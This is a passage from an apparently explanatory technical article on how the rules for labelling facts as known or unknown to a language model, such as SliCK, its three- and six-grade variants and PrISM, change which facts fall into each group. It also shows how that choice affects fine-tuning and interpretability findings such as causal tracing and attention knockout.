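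Gekhman and colleagues also repeated the grading with fewer than ten prompts. With fewer prompts, the model gave correct answers for more of the facts graded Unknown after fine-tuning, so using all ten had removed facts that didn't belong in that category. They conclude that using several sets of examples is crucial. But each prompt also adds 17 answers, and any extra answers would make a correct one more likely. Separating the two effects would require comparing ten prompts with 17 answers each against one prompt with 170.

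All this evidence comes from one model and one dataset. Gekhman and colleagues explain that grading all their facts took more than 15 million model runs, which made it hard to repeat the study on other models.

### SliCK on other models

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used SliCK on three open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The facts again came from EntityQuestions, but the paper used 20 prompts with three solved examples each.

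On 3,530 facts, they classed 46.6 percent as HighlyKnown, 32.4 percent as MaybeKnown, 5.3 percent as WeaklyKnown and 15.8 percent as Unknown. The share counted as known is 47 percent if only HighlyKnown facts qualify, 79 percent if MaybeKnown facts are included, and 84 percent if WeaklyKnown facts are too. Kaplan and colleagues had kept only four relations, partly because each had at least 30 percent HighlyKnown facts, so these shares don't show that the models know far more than PaLM 2-S. On test facts from the same four relations, PaLM 2-S had 60 percent HighlyKnown and 8 percent Unknown.

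HighlyKnown is also a stricter grade in the newer study, because it requires a correct answer under every prompt and that study uses 20 prompts instead of ten. If a model's greedy answer to a question is right after 95 percent of all possible sets of examples, the fact is graded HighlyKnown with probability 0.60 under ten prompts and 0.36 under 20.

The results support the distinction between the two upper grades. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on facts outside the training set. Learning new facts made the models less accurate on facts they already knew, especially MaybeKnown ones. For the smallest model, accuracy fell by about 13 points on HighlyKnown facts and by 21 points, from 64 to 43 percent, on MaybeKnown facts. For the two larger models, it fell by 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown facts and by 18 to 19 on MaybeKnown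 facts. This makes it less likely that the grades describe only PaLM 2-S, though the dataset is the same and none of the three models is recent.

The WeaklyKnown category is harder to interpret. The smallest model's baseline accuracy on these facts was 15 to 17 percent, although by definition its greedy answer had been wrong with all 20 prompts. The evaluation must have differed from the grading in some way, such as the prompt or the answer matching. Accuracy fell to 4 or 5 percent after fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts alone, but stayed at about 14 percent when the training set included Unknown facts. PaLM 2-S showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 9.0 percent after training on HighlyKnown facts and 14.1 percent after training on the natural mix. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may suppress recall of weakly stored ones. How well a model seems to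 know its WeaklyKnown facts depends heavily on its training before the test.

For their main experiments, Kaplan and colleagues dropped both middle grades and compared only HighlyKnown with Unknown. They wanted training facts that would teach the question format without adding knowledge, and test facts whose loss would clearly count as forgetting. This avoids the trade-off between the three cuts, since both groups are fairly pure. But it leaves out 38 percent of the facts on these four relations and would leave out 42 percent of the training facts for PaLM 2-S. The results for MaybeKnown facts show that a difference between the two extreme groups doesn't necessarily extend to the facts in between.

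### A version with three grades

Grading a fact without the sampled answers takes only ten model runs. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) graded 21,036 facts this way before and after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, to see which facts changed grade. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The facts came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

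The model answered each question ten times, each time with a different four-example prompt. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model was right every time, MaybeKnown if it was right only sometimes, and Unknown if it was never right. (One table in the paper misprints the condition for Unknown, but the text gives it correctly.) There were 2,732 HighlyKnown facts (13 percent), 3,931 MaybeKnown (19 percent) and 14,373 Unknown (68 percent).

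Without the WeaklyKnown grade, facts like Scott McGrew's profession count as Unknown. For PaLM 2-S, merging the two lowest grades would put half of all the training facts in the unknown group, and a third of those would be facts the model had produced at least once. So the "Unknown" facts that Pletenev and colleagues used as new knowledge probably included some that their model had already partly learned.

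Other parts of the labelling rule also changed. The solved examples came from a trivia dataset rather than the relation being tested, so they gave the model less guidance on the expected kind of answer. Matching was more lenient, accepting any answer that contained the reference answer or one of its aliases. The model also refused to answer in 15 percent of cases, whereas PaLM 2-S would be expected to refuse less often because it had no instruction training. After Pletenev and colleagues trained the model on a single new fact, refusals fell from 3,189 to 758, so some facts had evidently been labelled Unknown because the model declined to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge.

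The same experiment shows why a middle grade is useful. After training on that one fact, 3.4 percent of the facts had moved to a higher grade and 5.3 percent to a lower one. If these are shares of all 21,036 facts, about 1,800 had moved. Only four went from Unknown to HighlyKnown and five from HighlyKnown to Unknown, so nearly all the moves were into or out of MaybeKnown. If MaybeKnown had been merged with either of the other grades, many of these small changes would have looked like facts learned or forgotten.

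### A version with six grades

SliCK puts all facts without a right answer in one group. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, divide that group by how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer. They take one greedy and six sampled answers per question. If at least one is right, the fact gets one of three known grades, with the same names as in SliCK. If none is right, they compute the share of the most frequent answer:

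P_confidence = max_i (f_i / n)

Here f_i is the number of times that answer i appears among the n answers. The fact is Confident Unknown if all the answers are the same, Unconfident Unknown if they all differ, and May Confident Unknown otherwise. For example, if a model is asked for the largest planet, the fact is Confident Unknown if the model answers Saturn every time and Unconfident Unknown if it names a different wrong planet each time.

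Two of the three worked examples in the paper's appendix don't follow this rule. In both, the fact is graded unknown, but the list of answers includes the correct one, "Jupiter", so the fact should have a known grade.

This scheme can separate a firm misconception from a guess, which neither SliCK nor the three-grade version can do. The distinction matters for interpretability because a model may compute the two kinds of wrong answer differently. Fang and Tang found that more accurate models had more Highly Known facts but also more Confident Unknown ones, and fewer facts in most of the grades between them. Tan and colleagues reported a somewhat similar result, finding that larger models make about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more.

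With so few samples, the grades are noisy. If each sample has a 5 percent chance of being correct, all six will be wrong 74 percent of the time, so many facts that would be WeaklyKnown under SliCK must end up in one of the three unknown grades. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all six samples only 53 percent of the time. The grade also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are only four possible wrong answers, six wrong samples must include a repeat, so the fact can't be graded Unconfident Unknown.

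One of Fang and Tang's results is hard to reconcile with their definitions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Confident Unknown facts, measured at each layer, was 31 percent at the top, although none of the answers used to grade those facts had been right. The layer measurements may have used a different prompt or matching rule.

MaybeKnown also has a different meaning here. In SliCK, it means that the greedy answer changes with the solved examples. Fang and Tang have only one greedy answer, so they use the label when that answer is right and at least one sampled answer is wrong. The table shows how the three schemes would grade the same invented facts.

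| How the model answers | SliCK | Three grades | Six grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer right with all ten prompts, some samples wrong | HighlyKnown | HighlyKnown | Usually Maybe Known |
| Greedy answer right with six of ten prompts | MaybeKnown | MaybeKnown | Depends on the prompt used |
| Greedy answer always wrong, a few samples right | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | Weakly Known, or unknown if the samples miss |
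| The same wrong answer every time | Unknown | Unknown | Confident Unknown |
| A different wrong answer every time | Unknown | Unknown | Unconfident Unknown |

### When a correct rate is better than a grade

SliCK computes two rates for each fact but loses most of their detail when it groups facts into categories. MaybeKnown, for example, includes both facts with one correct greedy answer out of ten and facts with nine. The rates are therefore better than the categories for testing whether an internal measurement, such as the indirect effect in causal tracing, grows with the strength of the model's knowledge.

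Correct rates are also easier to compare between studies than categories are. Using more prompts will put fewer facts in both HighlyKnown and Unknown, even with the same model. The expected correct rate stays the same if the added prompts are of the same kind and the temperature doesn't change, and the extra answers make the estimate more precise.

The precision of S is easy to overstate because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If all 160 sampled answers were independent draws with the same chance of success, the standard error of S would be at most 0.04. If answers to the same prompt agreed completely, the 160 answers would carry no more information than ten, and the standard error could be as high as 0.16.

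Grades are more useful when an experiment needs groups, or when two facts with similar rates differ in a way that matters. Someone who wants to trace a correct greedy answer has good reason to separate MaybeKnown from WeaklyKnown, even where the sampled rates overlap. Turning grades back into numbers is riskier. Fang and Tang give their six grades weights from 6 down to 1 and average them into a score for each model. A model with half its facts in Highly Known and half in May Confident Unknown would score 4, the same as a model with every fact in Weakly Known.

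If most rates lie near 0 or 1, the choice matters less. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that a continuous knowledge score in GPT and Llama models is concentrated at 1 for known facts and towards 0 for unknown ones, and concludes that models are rarely uncertain. Some of that separation may result from the labelling, if the same score decided which facts counted as known. SliCK put 42 percent of the training facts for PaLM 2-S in its two middle grades. This is consistent with the pattern, because one wrong greedy answer in ten is enough to make a fact MaybeKnown, and one right sample in 160 is enough to make it WeaklyKnown. Plotting G and S for all the facts would show how many have intermediate rates.

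## Which facts change groups when the rule changes

A plot of correct rates shows how many facts lie near a cutoff, but not which of them would change groups under another rule. The table uses six invented facts to show the main ways a fact can change groups. For each fact, suppose a researcher has a greedy answer to one standard prompt, greedy answers to ten few-shot prompts, 160 sampled answers, and greedy answers to four rewordings. The table gives the number of answers that exact match accepts.

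| Fact | Standard greedy answer | Correct greedy answers of 10 | Correct samples of 160 | Correct rewordings of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 10 | 160 | 4 |
| B | right | 6 | 95 | 2 |
| C | wrong | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| D | wrong | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| E | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E and F look the same here, but for E the model always gives a correct, less specific name, such as "marble" for "Tuckahoe marble", so lenient matching would accept all its answers. For F, all the answers are wrong, however lenient the matching.

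| Rule | Known facts | Number known |
|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer is right | A, B | 2 |
| All ten greedy answers are right | A | 1 |
| More than half of the samples are right | A, B | 2 |
| Any output is right | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| All four rewordings are right | A | 1 |
| Single greedy answer is right, lenient matching | A, B, E | 3 |

Only A and F keep the same label under every rule. B stops counting as known when the model must answer every prompt or every rewording correctly. C and D count as known only if one correct output is enough. The model answered C correctly in 44 percent of samples but D in only 2 percent, which may be lucky guessing. E's label depends entirely on the matching rule, so more prompts or samples wouldn't settle it.

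### Cross-tables and agreement

A cross-table sorts facts by their labels under two rules at once, which shows how they change groups. The number of known facts under each rule doesn't show these changes. The table below compares two of the rules above.

| | Known: single greedy answer, lenient matching | Unknown: single greedy answer, lenient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Known: any output, exact match | A, B | C, D |
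| Unknown: any output, exact match | E | F |

The labels agree for A, B and F, half of the six facts. Cohen's kappa corrects this agreement for chance. One rule labels four facts known and the other labels three, so random labels in those proportions would agree, on average, on (4/6 × 3/6) + (2/6 × 3/6) = 0.5 of the facts. Kappa is therefore (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0, which means the agreement is no better than chance. Six facts are too few for this value to mean much, but the same calculation applies to larger sets.

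Changing the prompt, like changing the temperature, can change which facts are in a group without changing the group's size. The model answered B correctly with six of the ten few-shot prompts and C with four. If the researcher had chosen a standard prompt with which the model got C right and B wrong, the single greedy rule would still have labelled two facts as known, but they would have been A and C. If success on B and C is independent across prompts, this happens with 16 percent of prompts.

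A cross-table also shows which way facts move between groups. The next table compares the strictest and loosest cutoffs of Gekhman and colleagues, using the grades they gave to 81,700 training facts for PaLM 2-S.

| | At least one of 170 answers right | No answer right |
|---|---|---|
| All ten greedy answers right (HighlyKnown) | 19,528 | 0 |
| Not all ten right | 34,499 | 27,673 |

Moving the cut relabels 42 percent of the facts. They all change in the same direction, because a fact that passes the strict rule must also pass the loose one. Kappa is low, at 0.28, but this is the highest value possible for groups of these sizes. A low kappa can therefore mean that the two rules pick out different facts or only that one is stricter. The four counts distinguish these cases, so they are worth publishing alongside kappa.

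Another common measure is the overlap of two groups, also called the Jaccard similarity or intersection over union. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of facts that two rules label known, then

J = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

The overlap between the unknown groups can be very different from the overlap between the known groups. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One was to add the option "none of the above" and count the answer as unknown if the model chose it. When they inserted extra spaces in the prompt for Mistral-7B, the known groups before and after the change had an overlap of 0.92, while the unknown groups had an overlap of 0.25. Out of 1,000 questions, that is roughly 900 known both times, 26 unknown both times and 78 that changed groups. The extra spaces would make little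 difference to someone studying what the model knows, but they would mostly change the set of questions for studying what it doesn't know.

The overlap also depends on the size of the groups. Two random groups that each contain a share s of the facts have an expected overlap of about s/(2 − s), which is 0.82 for s = 0.9 and 0.11 for s = 0.2. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports that the facts different models knew well overlapped by about 0.8 on one set of trivia questions and 0.6 on another. An overlap of 0.8 would be well above chance if each model knew half the facts, but close to chance if each knew nine in ten.

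### What comparisons on the same questions have found

Few studies label the same questions by two or more rules and report how many of them change groups. The closest studies vary only part of the rule or use multiple-choice questions, so no one has published an equivalent of the six-fact table for thousands of real facts.

The most useful evidence comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five decoding settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if at least one of these changes corrected it, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed uncertainty.

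With ten rewordings, 62 percent of the errors were correctable. A researcher who switched from a single answer to an "any correct output" rule would therefore move those facts from the unknown group to the known group. Most of them, like fact D, would be labelled known because of only a few correct answers. Gemma answered the median correctable question correctly with only 17 percent of the 30 rewordings, and Llama with 13 percent. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't make the reference answer more probable by giving hints, but some of the correct answers could still be lucky guesses.

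They recommend using about ten rewordings, because the labels then agree with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. Part of this agreement is automatic, since the ten are among the 30 and any question they correct also counts as corrected with all 30. Suppose ten rewordings correct 62 percent of the errors and 30 correct 71 percent. Kappa would be 0.8, but 9 percent of the errors would still change groups with the other 20 added. Ten rewordings are probably enough for comparing large groups. They are less reliable for studying only the facts the model never gets right, because the other 20 would correct about a quarter of the questions left in that group.

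Changing the decoding settings affected the labels less than the wording of the answers. Llama gave exactly the same text 34 percent of the time, but the label stayed the same 85 percent of the time.

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" changed the makeup of the group with no correct answer but hardly changed its size. Without that permission, 36 percent of the errors were confabulations and 2 percent involved expressed uncertainty, a total of 38 percent. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, the figures were 4 and 32 percent, a total of 36 percent. An interpretability study that counted all these facts as unknown would study mostly confident errors under the first condition and mostly facts on which the model sometimes declines to answer under the second.

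Zhao and colleagues compared six methods on the same models and questions, including the probability of the answer, the model's stated confidence and a classifier trained on hidden states. In the worst case they report, two methods agreed on only 7 percent of questions, which they attribute to very different rejection rates. If one method accepted 95 percent of questions and the other 3 percent, they would agree on only about 8 percent even if each accepted questions at random. The same two methods agreed on 54 percent of questions from another dataset. The result shows how much an uncalibrated threshold can matter, but it is weak evidence about whether the methods would rank the facts differently.

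Human labels provide better evidence about changes to the matching rule. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers from three models, then labelled the same answers with word-overlap scores and seven graders. They distinguish two instructions for a grader. Under the first, an answer fails if it contains anything that the reference answer doesn't support. Under the second, it fails only if it contradicts the reference answer or contains a false specific claim. If the reference answer is "Heinrich Greinacher", then "Heinrich Greinacher, a Swiss physicist" fails under the first instruction but passes under the second, because the extra detail is true.

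For most combinations of grader and model, the second instruction brought the labels closer to the person's and made the grader less likely to reject correct answers. A second person labelled a subset of 300 answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.81, still much higher than the automated methods reached. Valjakka and colleagues note that studies of hallucination detection use different cutoffs for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, including 0.3 and 0.5. If the reference answer is "Rome", the reply "It is in Rome" scores 2 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.4, so it would count as correct with a cutoff of 0.3 and wrong with a cutoff of 0.5.

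ROUGE can also mark wrong answers as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE at a threshold of 0.3 with a grader on 200 answers from a Mistral model, and found that ROUGE accepted many of the answers that people judged to be wrong. The sample was chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and the grader disagreed, so it can't show how often they disagree in general.

### Moving the cut changes the kinds of facts in each group

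The facts that change groups are not a random selection, which makes the changes matter more. The counts that Gekhman and colleagues give for each relation show this. Three of their 12 training relations have a country or a capital at one end: the country something is located in (P17 in Wikidata's numbering), the country it was created in (P495), and the capital of a place (P36). Together they make up 27 percent of the facts, but 72 percent of HighlyKnown and 6 percent of Unknown. By contrast, questions about where someone was born, where they were educated and which music label represents them make up 4 percent of HighlyKnown and 42 percent of Unknown.

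Comparing HighlyKnown with Unknown facts therefore partly means comparing facts about countries with facts about birthplaces, schools and record labels. Countries are also much easier to guess than record labels, because there are only about 200 of them and a model can often infer the right one from the sound of the subject's name.

A hypothetical probe that detects only which relation a question is about shows how far this could mislead a study. For each relation, it predicts the more common label. The table compares its accuracy under different cuts, calculated from the counts, with the accuracy of always predicting the larger group.

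| Known group | Unknown group | Country and capital relations in known group | Same relations in unknown group | Accuracy from relation alone | Accuracy from larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All other facts | 72% | 13% | 83% | 76% |
| HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown | All other facts | 48% | 7% | 71% | 51% |
| All but Unknown | Unknown | 38% | 6% | 68% | 66% |
| HighlyKnown | Unknown, middle grades left out | 72% | 6% | 85% | 59% |

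A probe could thus separate HighlyKnown from Unknown facts with 85 percent accuracy by detecting only each fact's relation, not whether the model knows the fact. Under the loosest cut, the relation barely predicts the label. If a real probe did better under the strict cut than under the loose one, the relations might explain the difference.

Changing the threshold for counting a fact as known can reverse which of two relations seems better known. PaLM 2-S got 22 percent of the facts about spouses right with every prompt, but only 3 percent of those about musical genres. If one correct answer in 170 is enough, 56 percent of the facts about spouses count as known, and 74 percent of those about genres. A genre is easier to guess by chance than a spouse's name. Genre names also overlap, so the model may answer "rock" after one set of examples and "alternative rock" after another, and exact match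 may accept only the first.

A threshold sometimes excludes whole relations before the comparison begins. Kaplan and colleagues kept only relations in which at least 30 percent of the facts were HighlyKnown. The same minimum would leave only three of PaLM 2-S's 12 training relations, all involving countries and capitals.

Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem in their fine-tuning data. For each relation, they counted the facts in the smallest grade and took that many from every grade, so that each single-grade training set had the same mix of relations. This left 6,142 facts per grade. They didn't balance the test facts this way, and the three country and capital relations make up 70 percent of the HighlyKnown test facts but 7 percent of the Unknown ones. Differences between relations may therefore explain some of the difference in accuracy between the grades after fine-tuning.

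Pooling datasets has the same effect. Valjakka and colleagues studied 900 answers, a third of them to questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. By their figures, those questions account for about 55 percent of the answers the person marked as hallucinated and 17 percent of the rest.

### Popularity, name length and answer frequency

Even within one relation, such as place of birth, the known and unknown groups differ in how popular their subjects are. Popular subjects appear in more text, so a model is more likely to know facts about them and is also more familiar with their names. A difference in hidden states between the groups could therefore reflect familiarity with names rather than knowledge of birthplaces.

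Li and Shi found that the choice of name explained 56 percent of the variation in whether a model recognised it, and the choice of model only 9 percent. Different models therefore tend to recognise the same names, so repeating a study on a second model won't remove the difference in popularity between the groups. Matching the groups on popularity helps only as far as the measure of popularity is good. In earlier work by Li, citation counts explained only about a third of the variation in whether a model recognised a researcher. Calderon and colleagues also found a much larger gap between rare and popular facts under their strict rule than under their loose one.

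Long names mainly affect labels based on sampled answers. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.85. Greedy decoding will produce the right name whether it has one token or five, because the correct token is always the most probable. Sampling at temperature 1 will produce a one-token name 85 percent of the time and a five-token name 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). Switching from the greedy rule to one that requires more than half of the samples to be right would therefore usually move the fact with the five-token name from known to unknown, even though the model gives each correct token the same probability.

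*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined cases in which a model knew the right answer but gave a wrong one with high certainty. These cases had shorter first tokens than others, across models, datasets and prompts. A researcher who sorted facts by certainty would therefore be sorting them partly by token length.

A labelling rule can count a fact as known when the model is only giving a common answer. Suppose 40 of 100 questions about where something was created have the answer "United States". If a model knows none of these facts and always answers "United States", 40 will count as HighlyKnown and 60 as Unknown. Requiring stricter agreement across prompts, samples or rewordings won't remove any of the 40. Because the known group contains only one answer, researchers using the logit lens might also see "United States" rise early in that group and conclude that the model retrieves known facts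 early.

### The cost of dropping the middle

Researchers often deal with doubtful labels by keeping only the extremes, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their main experiments. This makes the groups cleaner but less representative. For PaLM 2-S, this filter would remove 71 percent of the training facts about musical genres but only 20 percent of those about countries of creation. The remaining groups also differ more in other respects, which is why the imaginary probe that detects only the relation does best on them.

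The missing facts are also the ones that could show how an internal measurement changes with knowledge. Suppose the measurement is 0 for facts the model never gets right and 1 for facts it always gets right. It might rise steadily as the model gets a fact right more often, or jump to 1 as soon as the right answer becomes the most probable one. These patterns would suggest different mechanisms, but comparing only the extremes gives a difference of 1 in both cases.

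Dropping the middle also doesn't correct mistakes in matching. In the six-fact example, it removes B, C and D and leaves A to be compared with the unknown group, E and F. The model answers one of those two correctly every time, but with a less specific name.

After dropping the facts between HighlyKnown and Unknown, a researcher can balance the relations by taking equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts from each one. This would leave at most 7,164 facts in each group, and the two groups together would contain only 18 percent of the original 81,700 facts. The mix of relations would also be unusual, because few relations have many facts at both extremes. Questions about spouses and about where organisations were founded would make up 41 percent of the balanced groups, compared with 18 percent of the original facts.

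## Effects on studies of how correct answers are produced

Balancing relations helps when a researcher compares known facts with unknown ones, but the best-known studies of factual recall didn't make that comparison. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues kept the prompts that a model completed correctly, treated every correct answer as a recalled fact and averaged their measurements over the set. This rule counts lucky guesses and answers inferred from the subject's name as recalled facts. How much this matters depends on how many such answers there are and whether the model produces them differently from recalled facts.

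### From correct completions to a mechanism of recall

Both studies used CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues released with their paper. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue a template for each fact by greedy decoding, and kept the text if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. Everything before the object became the prompt, including any words the model had added. They traced a random 1,000 of these prompts, and the average probability of the correct token was only 27.0 percent. Geva and colleagues obtained their 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL in the same way, along with 1,199 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

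Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs mattered most at the subject's last token. Restoring MLP outputs there, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. They also restored a clean hidden state at that token while holding the MLPs there at their noised values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. The low-layer states therefore seem to need the MLPs above them to affect the answer. They proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add properties that the model has stored about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the prompt's last token.

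Geva and colleagues described recall as three steps. First, MLPs in the lower layers add information about the subject to the state at its last token. Information then moves from the words that express the relation to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the requested attribute from the subject's state.

To measure enrichment, they read the subject's state with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut it by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent. To measure extraction, they checked whether the top token of any attention update at the last position was the model's final answer. It was for 68.2 percent of prompts, but for only 30.2 percent when they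 blocked attention to the subject.

These figures are averages and rates over the whole set, and some individual prompts don't fit the pattern. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues show that the model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the title "Madame". For another prompt, no MLPs at the subject's name are decisive, and the model seems to guess "piano" from the word "performing". Both prompts passed the filter because the answers were correct.

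### An audit of the 1,209 prompts

Saynova and colleagues checked how many of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct completions might not have come from recall. They first posted their paper in 2024 and published it in a conference volume in July 2025.

They looked for three kinds of clue. A prompt has prompt bias if the model's answer is still among its ten most probable tokens after "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. To detect name bias, they checked whether the answer appeared in the top ten when the model completed "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and a similar sentence about cities. Lexical overlap means the answer matches part of the subject's name. A clue was present in 510 prompts: 335 had only prompt bias, 155 had only name bias and 20 had both. None had lexical overlap.

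Saynova and colleagues also used Wikipedia page views from 2019 as a popularity score. They consider it unlikely that the model had memorised the facts in the 365 prompts whose subject scored 1,000 or less. The table combines the two checks and leaves out 28 prompts, presumably because they have no popularity score.

| Popularity of the subject | Clue found | No clue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
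| 1,000 or less | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

That leaves 478 prompts, about 40 percent of the set, that may be exact recall. Some of these may still be guesses. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the audit couldn't check whether an answer was stable across wordings.

But 40 percent may also be too low, since a prompt can contain a clue that the model didn't use. The name check is especially doubtful for real people. If a model has stored that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish, it may complete the sentence about her name with "Sweden" because it recalls that fact, and the check would then count recall as a heuristic. By the paper's counts, the check found name bias in 175 of the 205 prompts where it applied, or 85 percent (a footnote gives 92.5), which is too many for it to separate recall from inference.

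In the table, clues turned up in 47 percent of the prompts about unpopular subjects and 41 percent of those about popular ones. If the model used clues mainly when it hadn't memorised the fact, and popularity were a good indicator of memorisation, the gap should be much wider. This is another reason for caution, because the checks probably detect questions that are easy to guess, whether or not the model had to guess.

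There is better evidence for prompt bias. Saynova and colleagues measured how much adding noise to the subject lowered the answer's probability. For 22 prompts the probability rose instead, and the prompt check had flagged 18 of these. One such pattern is "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". Across all the prompts, the relative drop in probability correlated with prompt bias at −0.41, so the answer tended to depend less on the subject when the check had found prompt bias.

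The audit also found defects caused by letting the model write part of the prompt. Some prompts give away the answer, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey". Eight contain "not", including a statement that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of "medicine". The filter accepted that completion because it contained the right word, although the sentence denies the fact.

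### Three tests and four groups

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets with a method they call PrISM, for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. It sorts predictions with three tests:

1. Is the model completing a fact? The predicted token must have the right type, such as a place after "was born in".
2. Is the prediction confident? It must be among the top three tokens for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
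3. Does the prediction rest on a heuristic? This test combines the checks for clues with the popularity score.

The facts cover seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work, and the wordings come from ParaRel. The table shows the four resulting groups for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Subjects | Condition on the prediction | Example | Prompts (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Real, from Wikipedia sentences | The sentence doesn't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" | 1,000 |
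| Guesswork | Real, popularity below 1,000 | Right type, but in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" | 3,282 (3,181) |
| Heuristics | Invented | Confident, with exactly one kind of clue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" | 8,352 (1,868) |
| Exact recall | Real, popularity above 1,000 | Confident, correct and without a detected clue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322 (191) |

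Saynova and colleagues count a prediction as neither guesswork nor confident if it reaches the top three for two, three or four wordings. They wanted clean examples of each kind rather than a label for every fact.

Unlike a greedy rule, the confidence rule also accepts the second and third most probable tokens, so a fact can enter the exact-recall group even if the correct answer never ranks first. The rule requires a prediction to reach the top three for at least five wordings, which makes it stricter for relations with fewer wordings. Place of birth has only five, so a prediction must reach the top three for all of them, while country of origin has 16. If a prediction reached the top three with probability 0.6 for each wording, independently of the others, it would pass 8 percent of the time for place of birth and over 99 percent of the time for country of origin.

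### Tracing and knockout in each group

Before averaging the traces, Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the probability that noise had removed:

NIE = (P_restored − P_noised) / |P_clean − P_noised|

They capped the result between −1 and 1. In an invented example, the probability of one prompt's answer falls from 0.90 to 0.10 with noise and recovers to 0.50 when a state is restored. For a second prompt, the probability falls from 0.06 to 0.02 and recovers to 0.04. The first recovers 40 percentage points and the second recovers two, so the first accounts for nearly all of an ordinary average, but both score 0.5 after normalisation.

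For each group, they traced 1,000 of the prompts with the highest output probabilities. Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. For generic text and guesswork, the decisive states were in late layers at the prompt's last token. Heuristics had no decisive position, although the subject's last token mattered somewhat more than for generic text. Traces of the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

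Saynova and colleagues then averaged over a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The middle-layer peak reappeared, although 67 percent of the prompts came from groups that don't show it clearly by themselves.

An average over all the prompts can show a clear effect at a layer even when most of that effect comes from exact recall. Suppose, for illustration, that 33% of the prompts involve exact recall, and that the normalised effect at a middle layer is 0.45 for those prompts and 0.05 for the rest. The average is then 0.33 × 0.45 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.18, which would stand out clearly if the other layers averaged 0.05. A narrow confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it reflects how precisely the average is estimated, not how much the prompts differ. Without normalisation, the exact-recall prompts contribute even more to the average, probably because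 their answers have higher probabilities.

The attention knockout results also differ between the groups. The table shows roughly how much the prediction's probability drops when the last token can't attend to the subject or to the other words.

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
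| Correct CounterFact completions (Geva and colleagues) | up to 60% | 35–45% |

For exact recall, information from the subject matters more than Geva and colleagues reported, and information from the other words in early layers seems to matter less. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures average over exact recall and guesswork. An equal mixture would match the earlier figure for the subject, (80 + 40)/2 = 60 percent, but so would three parts exact recall and one part heuristics with no drop at all, so we can't infer from the match what the CounterFact set contains. The difference for the other words is less certain, because the range for exact recall reaches the top of the earlier range. PrISM's prompts are also worded differently, as short templates that begin with the subject.

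The heuristics group combines different kinds of clue. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two main kinds, they found that blocking the subject raised the probability for prompts with prompt bias and slightly lowered it for those with name bias. These effects partly cancel in the combined average, so the group's small drop doesn't describe either kind well. The opposite signs make sense because the subject adds nothing when the answer comes from the rest of the prompt, whereas with name bias the subject is the clue, as when a Japanese-sounding name suggests "Japan".

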